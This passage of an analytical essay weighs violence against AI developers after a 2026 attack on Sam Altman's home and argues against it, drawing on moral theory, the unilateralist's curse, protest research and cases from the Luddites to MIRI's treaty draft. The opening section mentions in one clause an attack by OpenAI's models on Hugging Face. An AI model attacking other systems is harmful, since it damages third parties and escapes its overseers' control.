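Replaceability is awkward for the movement too, because engineers excuse staying by saying that somebody else would do the work if they left. Yudkowsky grants that this is true, whether or not it excuses them. But people who resign can explain why, and their explanations can have effects that hiring a replacement doesn't undo. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a senior safety researcher who still works at Anthropic responded by putting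 the odds that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%. By the next afternoon politicians of both parties were alarmed, though the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face had already unsettled Washington.

### The costs people predicted and the costs so far

If violence does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, even modest harm to the movement's other efforts is reason enough for its members to reject it. Writers on LessWrong predicted serious harm. They expected a single attack to make everyone who worries about AI look like an extremist, probably permanently, and politicians to cancel meetings with them. Governments would start treating AI safety as a security threat and make decisions in secret. Companies would stop outside audits and treat internal critics as suspects, while payment firms and web hosts would stop serving campaign groups. Frightened executives would speed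 up AI development instead of slowing it down. China, which doesn't tolerate private political violence, would refuse to deal with anyone linked to it, and hopes of an agreement between China and the United States would fade.

The April attack provides a rough check on some of these predictions, but not a fair test of all of them, because a murder would probably have provoked a much stronger reaction than a burnt gate did.

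The stigma came quickly. Within five days of the attack, Goldman was reporting on the questions that PauseAI and Stop AI faced. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI had to answer commentators who called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". But the stigma did not keep the subject out of politics. Five months later the subject alarmed both parties, and in November candidates backed by safety donors won seats in Congress.

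The prediction about security policy has come true only in a narrow sense. US Attorney Craig Missakian said the authorities would treat the attack as domestic terrorism (Fortune, 2026), but he was talking about one defendant's alleged crime, and people continued to argue over AI policy in legislatures, courts and elections. One failed firebombing in California provides very little evidence about China.

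The companies now watch their critics closely, though it's unclear how much of this is due to the attack. The Wall Street Journal reported that on 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and showed a guard an envelope with an executive's name on it. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence. In July Anthropic told the newspaper that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process".

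Daniel Boguslaw described more of the system in *The American Prospect* in September 2026, using job advertisements and a podcast interview with Anthropic's security managers. In one case, a monitoring service gave Anthropic an hour's warning that protesters had moved up a demonstration, and the company sent a visiting executive through a hotel's service entrance. One manager said the goal was to make threat management "predictive and preventative". An August job advertisement listed "activism", along with terrorism and crime, among the threats a new analyst would investigate.

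The firebombing doesn't explain all of this. The podcast dates from 2025, so Anthropic was already tracking protests before the attack, and Boguslaw doesn't link the two. OpenAI had also tightened its security earlier, during the scare over Kirchner, when it told staff to take off their badges on leaving the building and not to wear its logo. Companies also have legal worries. Anthropic reported one man to the police after he told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights". He later said he was joking. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes a legal expert who thought that the more people hate AI companies, the more pressure the companies will feel to report too many people.

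Routing an executive around a demonstration hurts nobody. Investigating activism as a threat is more worrying, because lawful protesters may end up in a company's files and employees who agree with them have a reason to keep quiet. Every further attack makes such monitoring easier to defend. So far the backlash has been milder and less permanent than people predicted, but it still outweighs the benefit of the attacks, which is roughly zero.

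Yudkowsky also argued from the taunts that supporters of faster AI must expect violence to help their side, because they would be afraid to goad anyone into it if they thought it would stop AI progress. This is shrewd advice for an angry young reader, but it is weak evidence, since people who taunt strangers online may not have thought about the consequences.

### Rules for people who make mistakes

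An attacker may accept all this and still believe that his case is an exception. Yudkowsky discussed that kind of confidence in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* in October 2008. He suggested that people evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for everyone's good, and then to use it for their own, without planning to. Ancestors who felt righteous as they took power would have left more descendants, who inherited the tendency.

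If Yudkowsky is right to compare the human mind to "corrupted hardware", a strong feeling that a murder or a power grab would help everyone is poor evidence that it would. He proposed firm rules, such as not murdering "even for the good of the tribe". Such a rule can't make an exception for beneficial murders, because anyone who wrongly believed a murder would be beneficial would think the exception applied.

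Yudkowsky applied the idea to the thought experiment in which the only way to save five people from a train is to push one person in front of it. A human being could reply that nobody is ever certain enough of such facts. Yudkowsky found that reply somewhat evasive, since life can force terrible choices on people, but he still wouldn't push anyone. He thought pushing might be right for a well-designed machine with no tendency to be corrupted by power. So he thinks the rule against murder holds because human beings get better results by keeping it, not because it is a basic moral truth.

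The evolutionary explanation is speculative, and Yudkowsky mentioned historical statistics without giving any. But people do deceive themselves about their motives, and someone who attacks a company to save humanity can also feel like a hero. According to the criminal complaint, Moreno-Gama wrote in his document that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example and show that he was sincere. An attack might well show that the attacker is sincere without making extinction any less likely.

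The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare had developed a more general theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which divides moral thinking into two levels. An imaginary "archangel" with complete information and no bias could work out the best act in each case. Ordinary people know too little, have too little time and tend to cheat in their own favour. Hare argued that they should use critical thinking in calm moments to choose good general principles, then follow these almost by instinct and feel bad about breaking them. Someone who is terrified of extinction and calculates that arson is justified is reasoning case by case, like the archangel, when his judgement is especially unreliable.

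Hare did let people return to critical thinking when their principles conflict, and a would-be attacker will say that his do, because he believes both that he mustn't kill and that he must prevent a disaster. Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) addresses this kind of conflict. Hooker, a rule consequentialist, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone accepted it, counting the burden of teaching it to each new generation. That code would certainly prohibit murder. But Hooker also includes a rule telling people to prevent disasters, which can override the others, because a code that forbade a lie even to avert a catastrophe would have awful results.

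Extinction would clearly be a disaster, but Hooker's exception for preventing disasters still has limits, because it has to work when nearly everyone accepts it, including people who misread evidence or believe in conspiracies. A rule that allowed people to kill whenever they believed it would prevent a disaster would probably cause many killings and prevent very few disasters. An exception limited to obvious disasters that the act would almost certainly avert should do much better. It would let an official break a promise to stop a flood, but it wouldn't let anyone firebomb a house because of a forecast.

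These theories also answer the claim that a consistent utilitarian must end up violent. In *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, published as the fraud at FTX was coming to light, Chappell (2022) called it "clearly daft" to do something disreputable whenever a crude sum of its most obvious effects comes out positive. A prudent utilitarian assumes that such sums are often wrong and that they leave out the harm done by being untrustworthy.

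Chappell has since contrasted "naive instrumentalism" with "principled proceduralism". A naive instrumentalist breaks a fair rule whenever that seems to help a good cause, whereas a principled proceduralist keeps it even when breaking it would help their own side. The contrast describes how people behave, whatever their moral theory, so a utilitarian can be a principled proceduralist and an activist who constantly talks about rights can be a naive instrumentalist.

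### One in a hundred

Even people with no bias towards power would attack too often if each decided alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgement, the step will happen more often than it should, because only one person has to go ahead.

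Suppose an attack would do more harm than good, and 100 people are considering it. Each has only a 1% chance of wrongly judging it to be good, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance that somebody attacks. With 1,000 people, that chance is over 99.99%.

A group of people with excellent judgement can therefore be more likely than not to produce a harmful attack, carried out by someone whose judgement failed. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compared this to an auction, where the winner valued the item more than everyone else did and so may have paid too much.

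Someone who knows about the curse can partly correct for it by asking why nobody else has acted. Suppose an attack is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 90% of the people who consider it would approve if it were good and 1% if it were bad. Someone who approves can then be about 99% sure of being right. If he learns that two equally well-informed people refused, his confidence should fall to about 48%, because a refusal is about ten times as likely if the attack is bad. A third refusal brings it down to about 8%. People also refuse because they fear prison, which makes their refusals weaker evidence. But many people have worried about AI for years, and nearly all of those who speak publicly about violence reject it and give their reasons.

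The 63% figure holds only if people make mistakes independently. If everyone read the same forum and made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of an attack would be only 1%. But their agreement would then be no stronger evidence than one person's opinion, so an attacker would have little reason to be more confident because his friends thought he was right.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should give some weight to the group's view instead of acting on their own. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that lone dissenters have often done a lot of good. It quotes the philosophers' admission that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, and a remark from their 2013 draft that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church. It also cites Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the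 Vietnam War, and Oskar Schindler, who protected Jews from the Nazis.

These people were right to defy the authorities, but none of them asked the world to accept a killing on his private judgement. Galileo published a theory that others could test, Ellsberg released documents that others could read, and Schindler kept people alive. The case for conformity is weak for ideas and arguments but much stronger for acts that nobody can reverse, so "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which one reader of the essay suggested, is a good rule.

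AI companies face the same problem. If ten of them could each release an unsafe model, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one released it. People who fear extinction rightly complain that the most optimistic company can decide for everyone, but an attacker would be deciding for everyone in much the same way.

### What if violence worked?

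These arguments make some people uneasy because they seem to imply that violence would be fine if it worked. That is a fair complaint about the replaceability argument taken alone, since a determined reader might look for a facility that nobody could replace. The arguments about bias and the unilateralist's curse hold up better because they also give that reader reason to doubt that he has found one, but they still depend on the likely results of violence.

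Most people would say more simply that murder is wrong whatever it achieves. Someone who sets fire to a family's home wrongs the people asleep inside, and wrongs them just as much if the fire delays superintelligence by a year. PauseAI said that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his loved ones. Although Yudkowsky emphasizes consequences, he also ended his essay by hoping to save everyone, including Altman.

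This answer won't persuade someone who has already decided that enough lives can outweigh any rule, so the practical arguments are still worth making.

Others accept these arguments against attacking people but think attacking machines is different. Breaking equipment need not kill anyone, some of it is much harder to replace than an executive, and small armed groups have troubled powerful states for years. But halting an industry is much harder than troubling a state. Saboteurs would have to keep succeeding in many countries, against governments that see AI as vital to their security, until somebody learned how to make superintelligence safe. Their attacks could also kill patients, because hospitals and emergency services depend on some of the same cloud companies as AI developers.

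People who ask what to do if governments refuse to act often cite the armed resistance to the Nazis, which hardly anyone condemns. Resistance fighters faced a regime that had abolished lawful politics and was already murdering people, and delaying a train or hiding a family could save lives even if the war went on. Opponents of AI in the United States can still vote, sue and strike, and in 2026 some legislators were listening to them.

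If legislators stopped listening, people who expect catastrophe would have more reason to despair, but an attack would be no more likely to prevent the catastrophe. They could still campaign and, if they thought it justified, block doors and accept arrest, though this might fail even if they were right about the danger.

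## What does the record of violent and non-violent movements show?

Members of Stop AI cited research as well as principle to defend non-violence. The research began with Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compared 323 campaigns worldwide between 1900 and 2006. The non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%.

### What the study counted

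With about ten exceptions, Stephan and Chenoweth included only campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They found the non-violent ones in the academic literature, then asked experts on non-violence to check the list and suggest additions. They took the violent ones mostly from a database of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. A large but partial gain, such as local self-rule for a group that wanted independence, counted as "limited success", and a campaign still going in 2006 counted as a failure.

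Their explanation was that ordinary people join a peaceful campaign more readily than an armed one, and that a government that shoots unarmed crowds loses supporters at home and abroad. Soldiers may also refuse to fire on people who aren't threatening them. The figures support only some of this. Where governments cracked down violently, non-violent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. But non-violence had no statistically significant effect on whether security forces changed sides, although the theory had predicted one.

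Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had survived a campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. One organiser told Harvard Magazine that this had become "kind of a golden rule" among activists (*The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, 2025). In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people, but the rally outside Anthropic in November 2026 drew just over 100.

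*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the rule as a tendency rather than a law. Most successful non-violent movements mobilised less than 3.5% of the population, and one in Bahrain failed after mobilising more than 6%. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group that had built its strategy partly on the rule, identified another failure in Brunei in 1962, where 4% took part. High participation may also be partly a result of success, since people are more willing to join a movement that looks likely to win.

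The success rates have fallen since the original study. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019, using a slightly different test of success:

| Period | Non-violent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 (original study) | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. The average non-violent campaign drew 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers had come to rely on marches, which are quick to arrange online, and neglected strikes, which hurt an opponent more. The share of non-violent movements with a violent fringe had also risen, from about a third to more than half. Governments may also have got better at defeating protest, though Chenoweth thought the evidence for that was weaker.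 Harvard's Ash Center gives a bleaker figure on its page for the *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs. It says that mass movements for democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they cover different movements, so activists who quote either should say which movements it covers.

### Problems with the comparison

The original study acknowledged that it probably missed peaceful campaigns that the police crushed early, because scholars write about movements that grow large. This is a serious problem, since it makes non-violence look more successful than it is. The threshold of 1,000 deaths also excludes armed groups that failed early, which makes violence look more successful, but it excludes quick, successful uprisings too, which makes violence look less so. The political scientist Alexei Anisin argued that the data omit both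 failed non-violent movements and successful violent ones, and the combined effect of all these omissions is unknown.

The label "non-violent" is also loose. Because the violent campaigns came mostly from a list of civil wars, a movement whose members threw stones and burned police cars could count as non-violent. *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (Kadivar and Ketchley, 2018) examined 82 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2010 and found riots, street fighting or property destruction by the opposition in 30 of them. These included Chile, Poland and Serbia, which admirers of non-violence often cite. During Egypt's revolution in 2011, while peaceful crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square drew the world's attention, other people burned down between a quarter and a third of the country's police stations. The police withdrew from the streets and protesting became much safer, but the army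 took power two years later.

Kadivar and Ketchley also compared monthly counts of protest in 103 undemocratic countries from 1990 to 2004. A large rise in rioting (one standard deviation) was followed by a small increase, of about 8%, in the rate of political liberalisation the next month. The figure for demonstrations was 19%. When they put violent and peaceful protest into the same model, the effect of violence was no longer statistically significant. The riot counts are a crude measure, because they came from computer-coded news reports and included football riots. *Violence, what is it good for?* (Onursal, Hobbs and Wells, 2024) covers 119 countries from 1990 to 2019 and finds that governments made more concessions in years with more riots, though the relationship varied with how democratic the country was.

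Rioting doesn't reliably ruin a mass movement against a dictatorship, and may sometimes help it. It is much less clear that riots cause concessions, because a weak government is likely to face more riots and also to make more concessions.

The comparison of success rates can also mislead because movements may turn violent when they already have little chance of succeeding. *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule*, a discussion on an AI safety forum, illustrates this with hypothetical causes whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Those with less than a 10% chance turn violent out of desperation, which triples their chances. The peaceful campaigns then succeed 55% of the time on average and the violent ones 15%. Violence therefore appears to make success much less likely, although it raised the desperate campaigns' average chance from 5% to 15%. Chenoweth has tried to deal with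 this problem by adjusting for the regime's type, military strength and use of repression. These adjustments help, but no database records how hopeless a cause looked to its participants.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026), the newest and most damaging check, repeated and extended the analysis and found "no clear basis" for saying that non-violent campaigns are substantially more effective. Crabtree and Holbein stressed that this isn't evidence that non-violence backfires. The raw success rates still favour it, but campaigners can't accurately say that science has proved it works twice as well.

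This research covers riots by crowds and armed campaigns with thousands of fighters, not lone attackers. Terrorism is a closer comparison. Stephan and Chenoweth cite a study by Max Abrahms which found that terrorist groups achieved their policy aims only 7% of the time, even though those groups had members, money and sometimes a friendly government.

### How voters reacted to riots

An AI safety movement in a democracy needs votes more than it needs soldiers to change sides, so research on elections is more relevant to it. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. Non-violent protests, especially those attacked by police or white mobs, led newspapers to write about civil rights. When protesters started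 the violence, coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and disorder.

Places that have riots differ from places that don't, so Wasow needed something that affected rioting but had no connection with politics, and he used rain. After Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, riots broke out in more than 100 cities, but fewer people riot in the rain. Comparing wetter counties with drier ones, he estimated that violent protest moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points that November. Richard Nixon won the national vote by less than one point, and Wasow concluded that the riots had probably decided the election.

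The method works only if rain in April affected votes in November solely through the riots. Jonathan Mellon, another political scientist, has listed nearly 200 things that earlier studies had linked to the weather, any of which might bias an analysis of this kind. Neighbouring counties also get the same rain, so there are fewer independent comparisons than counties. Wasow's estimate has a wide range, so its exact size is uncertain.

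Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found the opposite result when they studied the 1992 Los Angeles riot, in which more than 60 people died. The riot followed the acquittal of police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. Californians voted about five weeks later. The researchers compared support for spending on public schools with support for spending on universities, before and after the riot, because voters were more likely to connect schools with the problems of poor neighbourhoods. Support shifted markedly towards spending on schools, apparently because both Black and white residents who favoured such policies became more likely to vote. The effect on participation was still visible more than a decade later.

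Both findings could be right. Wasow studied a national election in which many white voters lived far from the riots and saw them on television. Enos and colleagues studied a fairly liberal city whose residents had just seen film of the injustice that provoked the riot. An attack by one frightened person on an executive's home differs from both cases but is more like Wasow's, because most voters would learn of it from the news and it wouldn't be evidence that thousands of their neighbours shared the grievance.

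Experiments avoid some of these difficulties by randomly assigning what people read. A meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined experiments in which people read about violent or non-violent protesters and then said how much they supported the cause. Non-violent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. Violent protest had an average effect of −0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12), which is compatible with a modest backlash, no effect, or a slight benefit.

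A violent protest can also help the other side. In an experiment with 800 Americans, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2018) described a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. When the description said the counter-protesters were violent, readers thought them less reasonable, supported them less, and supported the white nationalists more.

Such experiments measure what someone feels a few minutes after reading a short article. They don't capture the effects of fear, repeated news coverage or a minister's decision to make a concession to end the trouble. Published research may also be a biased sample, because journals prefer clear results to null ones and a researcher who found that violence works might expect the finding to be poorly received. Enos and colleagues did publish an unwelcome finding in a leading journal, so such results can get published.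 But unpublished results can skew any meta-analysis, and nobody can say precisely how far this one exaggerates the advantage of non-violence.

### The radical flank effect

A violent wing might lose support and still help the moderates in its movement. Social scientists call its influence on the rest of the movement, good or bad, the radical flank effect. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) summarise how extremists may help moderates by making them seem easier to negotiate with, attracting outside support to them, or creating a crisis that a government resolves by giving the moderates what they want. Herbert Haines, who developed the idea in the 1980s, found that donations to moderate civil rights groups rose as Black politics became more radical in the 1960s.

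Chenoweth and Schock tested the effect of having an armed movement alongside the non-violent campaigns in the original data. It made no significant direct difference to whether a campaign succeeded, but it tended to lower participation, which does affect success. A summary by PeaceWorker concludes that adding violence isn't generally helpful. The individual cases are more mixed, and moderates sometimes won alongside armed allies.

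Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments in which 2,772 people read about moderate and radical groups in the animal-rights and climate movements. When the radical group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, readers saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Extreme demands without extreme tactics didn't have this effect. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) had already found in six experiments that extreme tactics reduce support for the movement whose members use them. A radical group can therefore help a moderate one while making the cause as a whole less popular.

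Researchers have also studied how climate protests affect public opinion outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same group of about 1,400 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate conference took place in the same fortnight, so other news could explain part of the change. In Germany, Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl (2024) found that concern about climate change rose by roughly one percentage point after climate protests, including disruptive ones.

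These results are modestly encouraging for protesters who block doors. They don't support firebombing, because Just Stop Oil's blockades were non-violent. They also don't account for the legal consequences. Parliament passed tougher protest laws in 2023, and the following year a court sentenced five people to between four and five years in prison for planning the M25 protest.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of protest against AI. The flank effect may be less helpful there, because people who can't tell the moderates from the radicals will blame the moderates for what the radicals do. Readers in the experiments could easily tell the two groups apart, but after the attack on Altman's home, commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist".

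### The Luddites

Averages across hundreds of campaigns for independence are weak evidence about stopping a machine, so we have to look at a few individual cases. The best known began in 1811 among the stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire, who signed threatening letters in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. They mostly objected to employers who used knitting frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings and pay lower wages, and within about a year they had smashed roughly 1,000 frames. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire, whose skilled trade was disappearing altogether, attacked the machines that replaced them. In April 1812 a group of them murdered a mill owner.

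The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made frame-breaking a capital crime. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The stocking-makers had also sought help from Parliament, where a bill to regulate their trade passed the Commons in 1812, but the Lords rejected it.

Some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay for a while, but the Luddites didn't stop the spread of the machines, and within a generation the Yorkshire cloth finishers' trade had gone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", a sensible tactic for workers who could not legally form unions. E. P. Thompson saw in it the beginnings of a revolutionary movement, while Malcolm Thomis thought the Luddites cared about little besides wages.

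Farm labourers did better in 1830, when they broke threshing machines across southern England in the Swing riots. Courts transported nearly 500 of them and hanged 19. Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued that the machines were slow to return. But labour was cheap in the south, so a threshing machine saved a farmer little and was easy to give up. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places close to the riots were also more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform the next year. This is some of the best evidence that violence against property can influence politics, though it comes from a country where few men and no women could vote for Parliament.

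### The suffragettes

Malm counts the suffragettes among the movements that gained from militancy. The Women's Social and Political Union, which Emmeline Pankhurst founded in Manchester in 1903, started by heckling ministers and moved on to breaking windows. From 1912 until war broke out in 1914, its members carried out more than 300 arson and bomb attacks on empty houses, churches, railway property and post boxes. The leaders said they meant to spare human life, but the attacks burned postal workers, and some historians attribute several deaths to the campaign.

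British women over 30 who met a property qualification got the vote in 1918, and historians still argue about why. The votes in Parliament before the war offer little evidence that militancy helped. In May 1911, during a truce in the suffragettes' militant campaign, a women's suffrage bill passed its second reading in the Commons by 255 votes to 88. In March 1912, a few weeks after suffragettes had smashed shop windows across central London, a similar bill lost by 222 to 208. The window-smashing gave wavering members a reason or an excuse to oppose the bill, but it wasn't the only cause of the defeat. Irish members voted against the bill to protect their plans for home rule, and a coal strike kept some Labour members away.

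Historians who credit the militants argue that militancy made the issue impossible to ignore, and that ministers in 1917 didn't want the attacks to resume after the war. The much larger non-violent suffrage societies also grew quickly during the militant years, so the militants seem to have helped them (a positive flank effect). Sceptics answer that the war mattered more than militancy. Soldiers abroad had lost the vote because they no longer met the residence rule, so Parliament had to rewrite the law anyway, and Asquith, who had opposed women's suffrage, was no longer prime minister. New Zealand, Australia, Finland and Norway had already given women the vote without a bombing campaign. Militancy may have brought the British reform forward or set it back by a few years, and we can't tell which from the surviving evidence.

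### The campaign against nuclear power

The anti-nuclear movement is the nearest precedent for a campaign against a powerful technology that experts disagree about. In February 1975, farmers, wine growers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany. A court suspended construction, and the plant was never built. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear power station, and it never produced power.

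Other protests failed. At Brokdorf in northern Germany, demonstrators fought the police in several large battles, and the reactor opened in 1986. In 1977, police arrested 1,414 people who had peacefully occupied the site of two reactors at Seabrook, New Hampshire. One reactor opened in 1990, after the builder had abandoned the other and gone bankrupt.

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. How much credit the anti-nuclear movement deserves depends on how much of the rise in costs came from the delays and safety rules it had demanded. In his 1986 comparison of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, Herbert Kitschelt emphasised political institutions. Protesters delayed construction more easily where courts and licensing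 bodies let them intervene, whereas France, whose government could override them, went on building.

The Lemóniz nuclear plant in northern Spain is evidence against the claim that violence never stops a technology. The Basque separatist group ETA attacked the plant during construction, killing several workers, and later murdered two senior engineers. Work stopped in 1982 and never resumed, probably in part because of the murders. But ETA was an organisation that killed more than 800 people over several decades, and the owners couldn't move a half-built reactor. A large peaceful movement also opposed the plant, and many of the same people went on strike against ETA after one of the murders. Spain had also planned more reactors than it could afford. In 1984 the government halted five of them, including some that ETA had never attacked. Spain still runs other nuclear plants.

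A movement's success can also do harm. Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that earlier closures had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because fossil-fuel power stations replaced some of the lost electricity. A halt to AI could also cause deaths if it delayed new cures.

### Animal-rights militants

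Militants have also tried to destroy a single company by frightening everyone who did business with it. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty began in Britain in 1999 as a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, which tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. Many supporters only demonstrated, but others harassed and threatened the company's staff, customers, banks and insurers. In 2001, attackers beat its managing director outside his home.

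The campaign against Huntingdon nearly worked at first. The company's share price collapsed, its bank withdrew, and the New York Stock Exchange postponed its listing in 2005. But the British government helped the company get banking and insurance, and both Britain and the United States passed laws against this kind of campaign. Courts in both countries jailed the organisers, in one case for 11 years. The company survived under another name.

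Smaller targets gave in to intimidation. A family in Staffordshire stopped breeding guinea pigs for research after a campaign lasting years, during which activists stole a relative's body from a churchyard. But the industry as a whole was not defeated. British laboratories recorded about 2.7 million procedures on animals in 2000 and about 4.1 million in 2013, although much of the increase came from breeding genetically modified mice. Observers disagree about how much work moved abroad because of the militants and how much for ordinary commercial reasons.

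Lawful campaigners achieved something more durable. Britain stopped licensing animal tests for cosmetics in 1998, and from 2013 the European Union banned the sale of cosmetics newly tested on animals anywhere in the world. The EU ban addressed replaceability directly, because a company that wanted to sell in Europe gained nothing by moving its tests to another country. But cosmetics were an easier target than medicine, because few people think a new cosmetic is worth much animal suffering.

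### What carries over to AI

The success rates of 53% for non-violent campaigns and 26% for violent ones are the least relevant evidence for someone who wants Congress to regulate AI, because Stephan and Chenoweth deliberately left out reform movements such as the American civil rights movement. The research on voters is more relevant, but it is also limited, because most voters are already wary of AI and few of these studies measured whether protest makes legislators act on an opinion that people already hold.

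The explanation for these figures may be more useful than the figures themselves. Non-violent movements win when people a regime depends on stop cooperating with it. An AI company depends on its researchers, as OpenAI's board found when the company's staff revolted in 2023. If a large share of the researchers at every leading company refused to train more capable systems, they would slow the work more than any march could. But nobody has organised such a strike, and many researchers wouldn't join one.

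The technology cases suggest that campaigns are most likely to succeed against a technology that stands in one place, needs a licence and earns little money. Data centres stand in one place and need permission, but developers can build elsewhere, and investors expect enormous profits. When Austria rejected nuclear power, Austrians avoided the risk of an accident at their own plant, whatever France did. A country that gave up superintelligence unilaterally would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by one built elsewhere.

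Almost none of this evidence concerns agreements between rival states. An American movement could win every election it contested and still have no influence over a laboratory in China, where the authorities would quickly stop protests like its own. The movement could only persuade its own government to seek a treaty, which would depend on inspections, bargaining and whatever force governments were prepared to use.

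## May states use force to stop dangerous AI?

A treaty against superintelligence would need a way to deal with governments that ignored it. Yudkowsky proposed one in *TIME* in March 2023, after an open letter had asked laboratories to pause for six months. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the largest computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and keep lowering the permitted amount of computing as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the governments inside it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

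Yudkowsky later explained that he meant conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other side's retaliation. In an earlier interview he had imagined a treaty enforced with nuclear weapons, a remark he has withdrawn and apologised for. His essay of April 2026, written after the attack on Altman's home, restated the plan. The chips that train and run large models would be kept in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If North Korea stole chips and built its own data centre, diplomats would warn it that the allies would destroy the site unless North Korea shut it down. He thinks many wars start because one government fails to predict when another will fight, so he wants the threat to be explicit and early.

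The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty based on this idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored site.

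The draft also prohibits research into more efficient training. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, and at that rate a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years. A site that small would be hard for inspectors to find, and states would have to find it before they could bomb it.

Article XII of the draft would let members take "Protective Actions" against any country, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not take territory or change the regime. A country could leave the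 agreement after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence.

These safeguards are more detailed than those in many real treaties, but they have weak points. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would review each action afterwards. The draft requires consensus in the Council before a surprise inspection. If the same rule applied to reviews, either country could block criticism of its own strikes. Attackers' duty to limit harm to civilians would apply only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is looser than the existing law of war. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

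### Deterrence without a treaty

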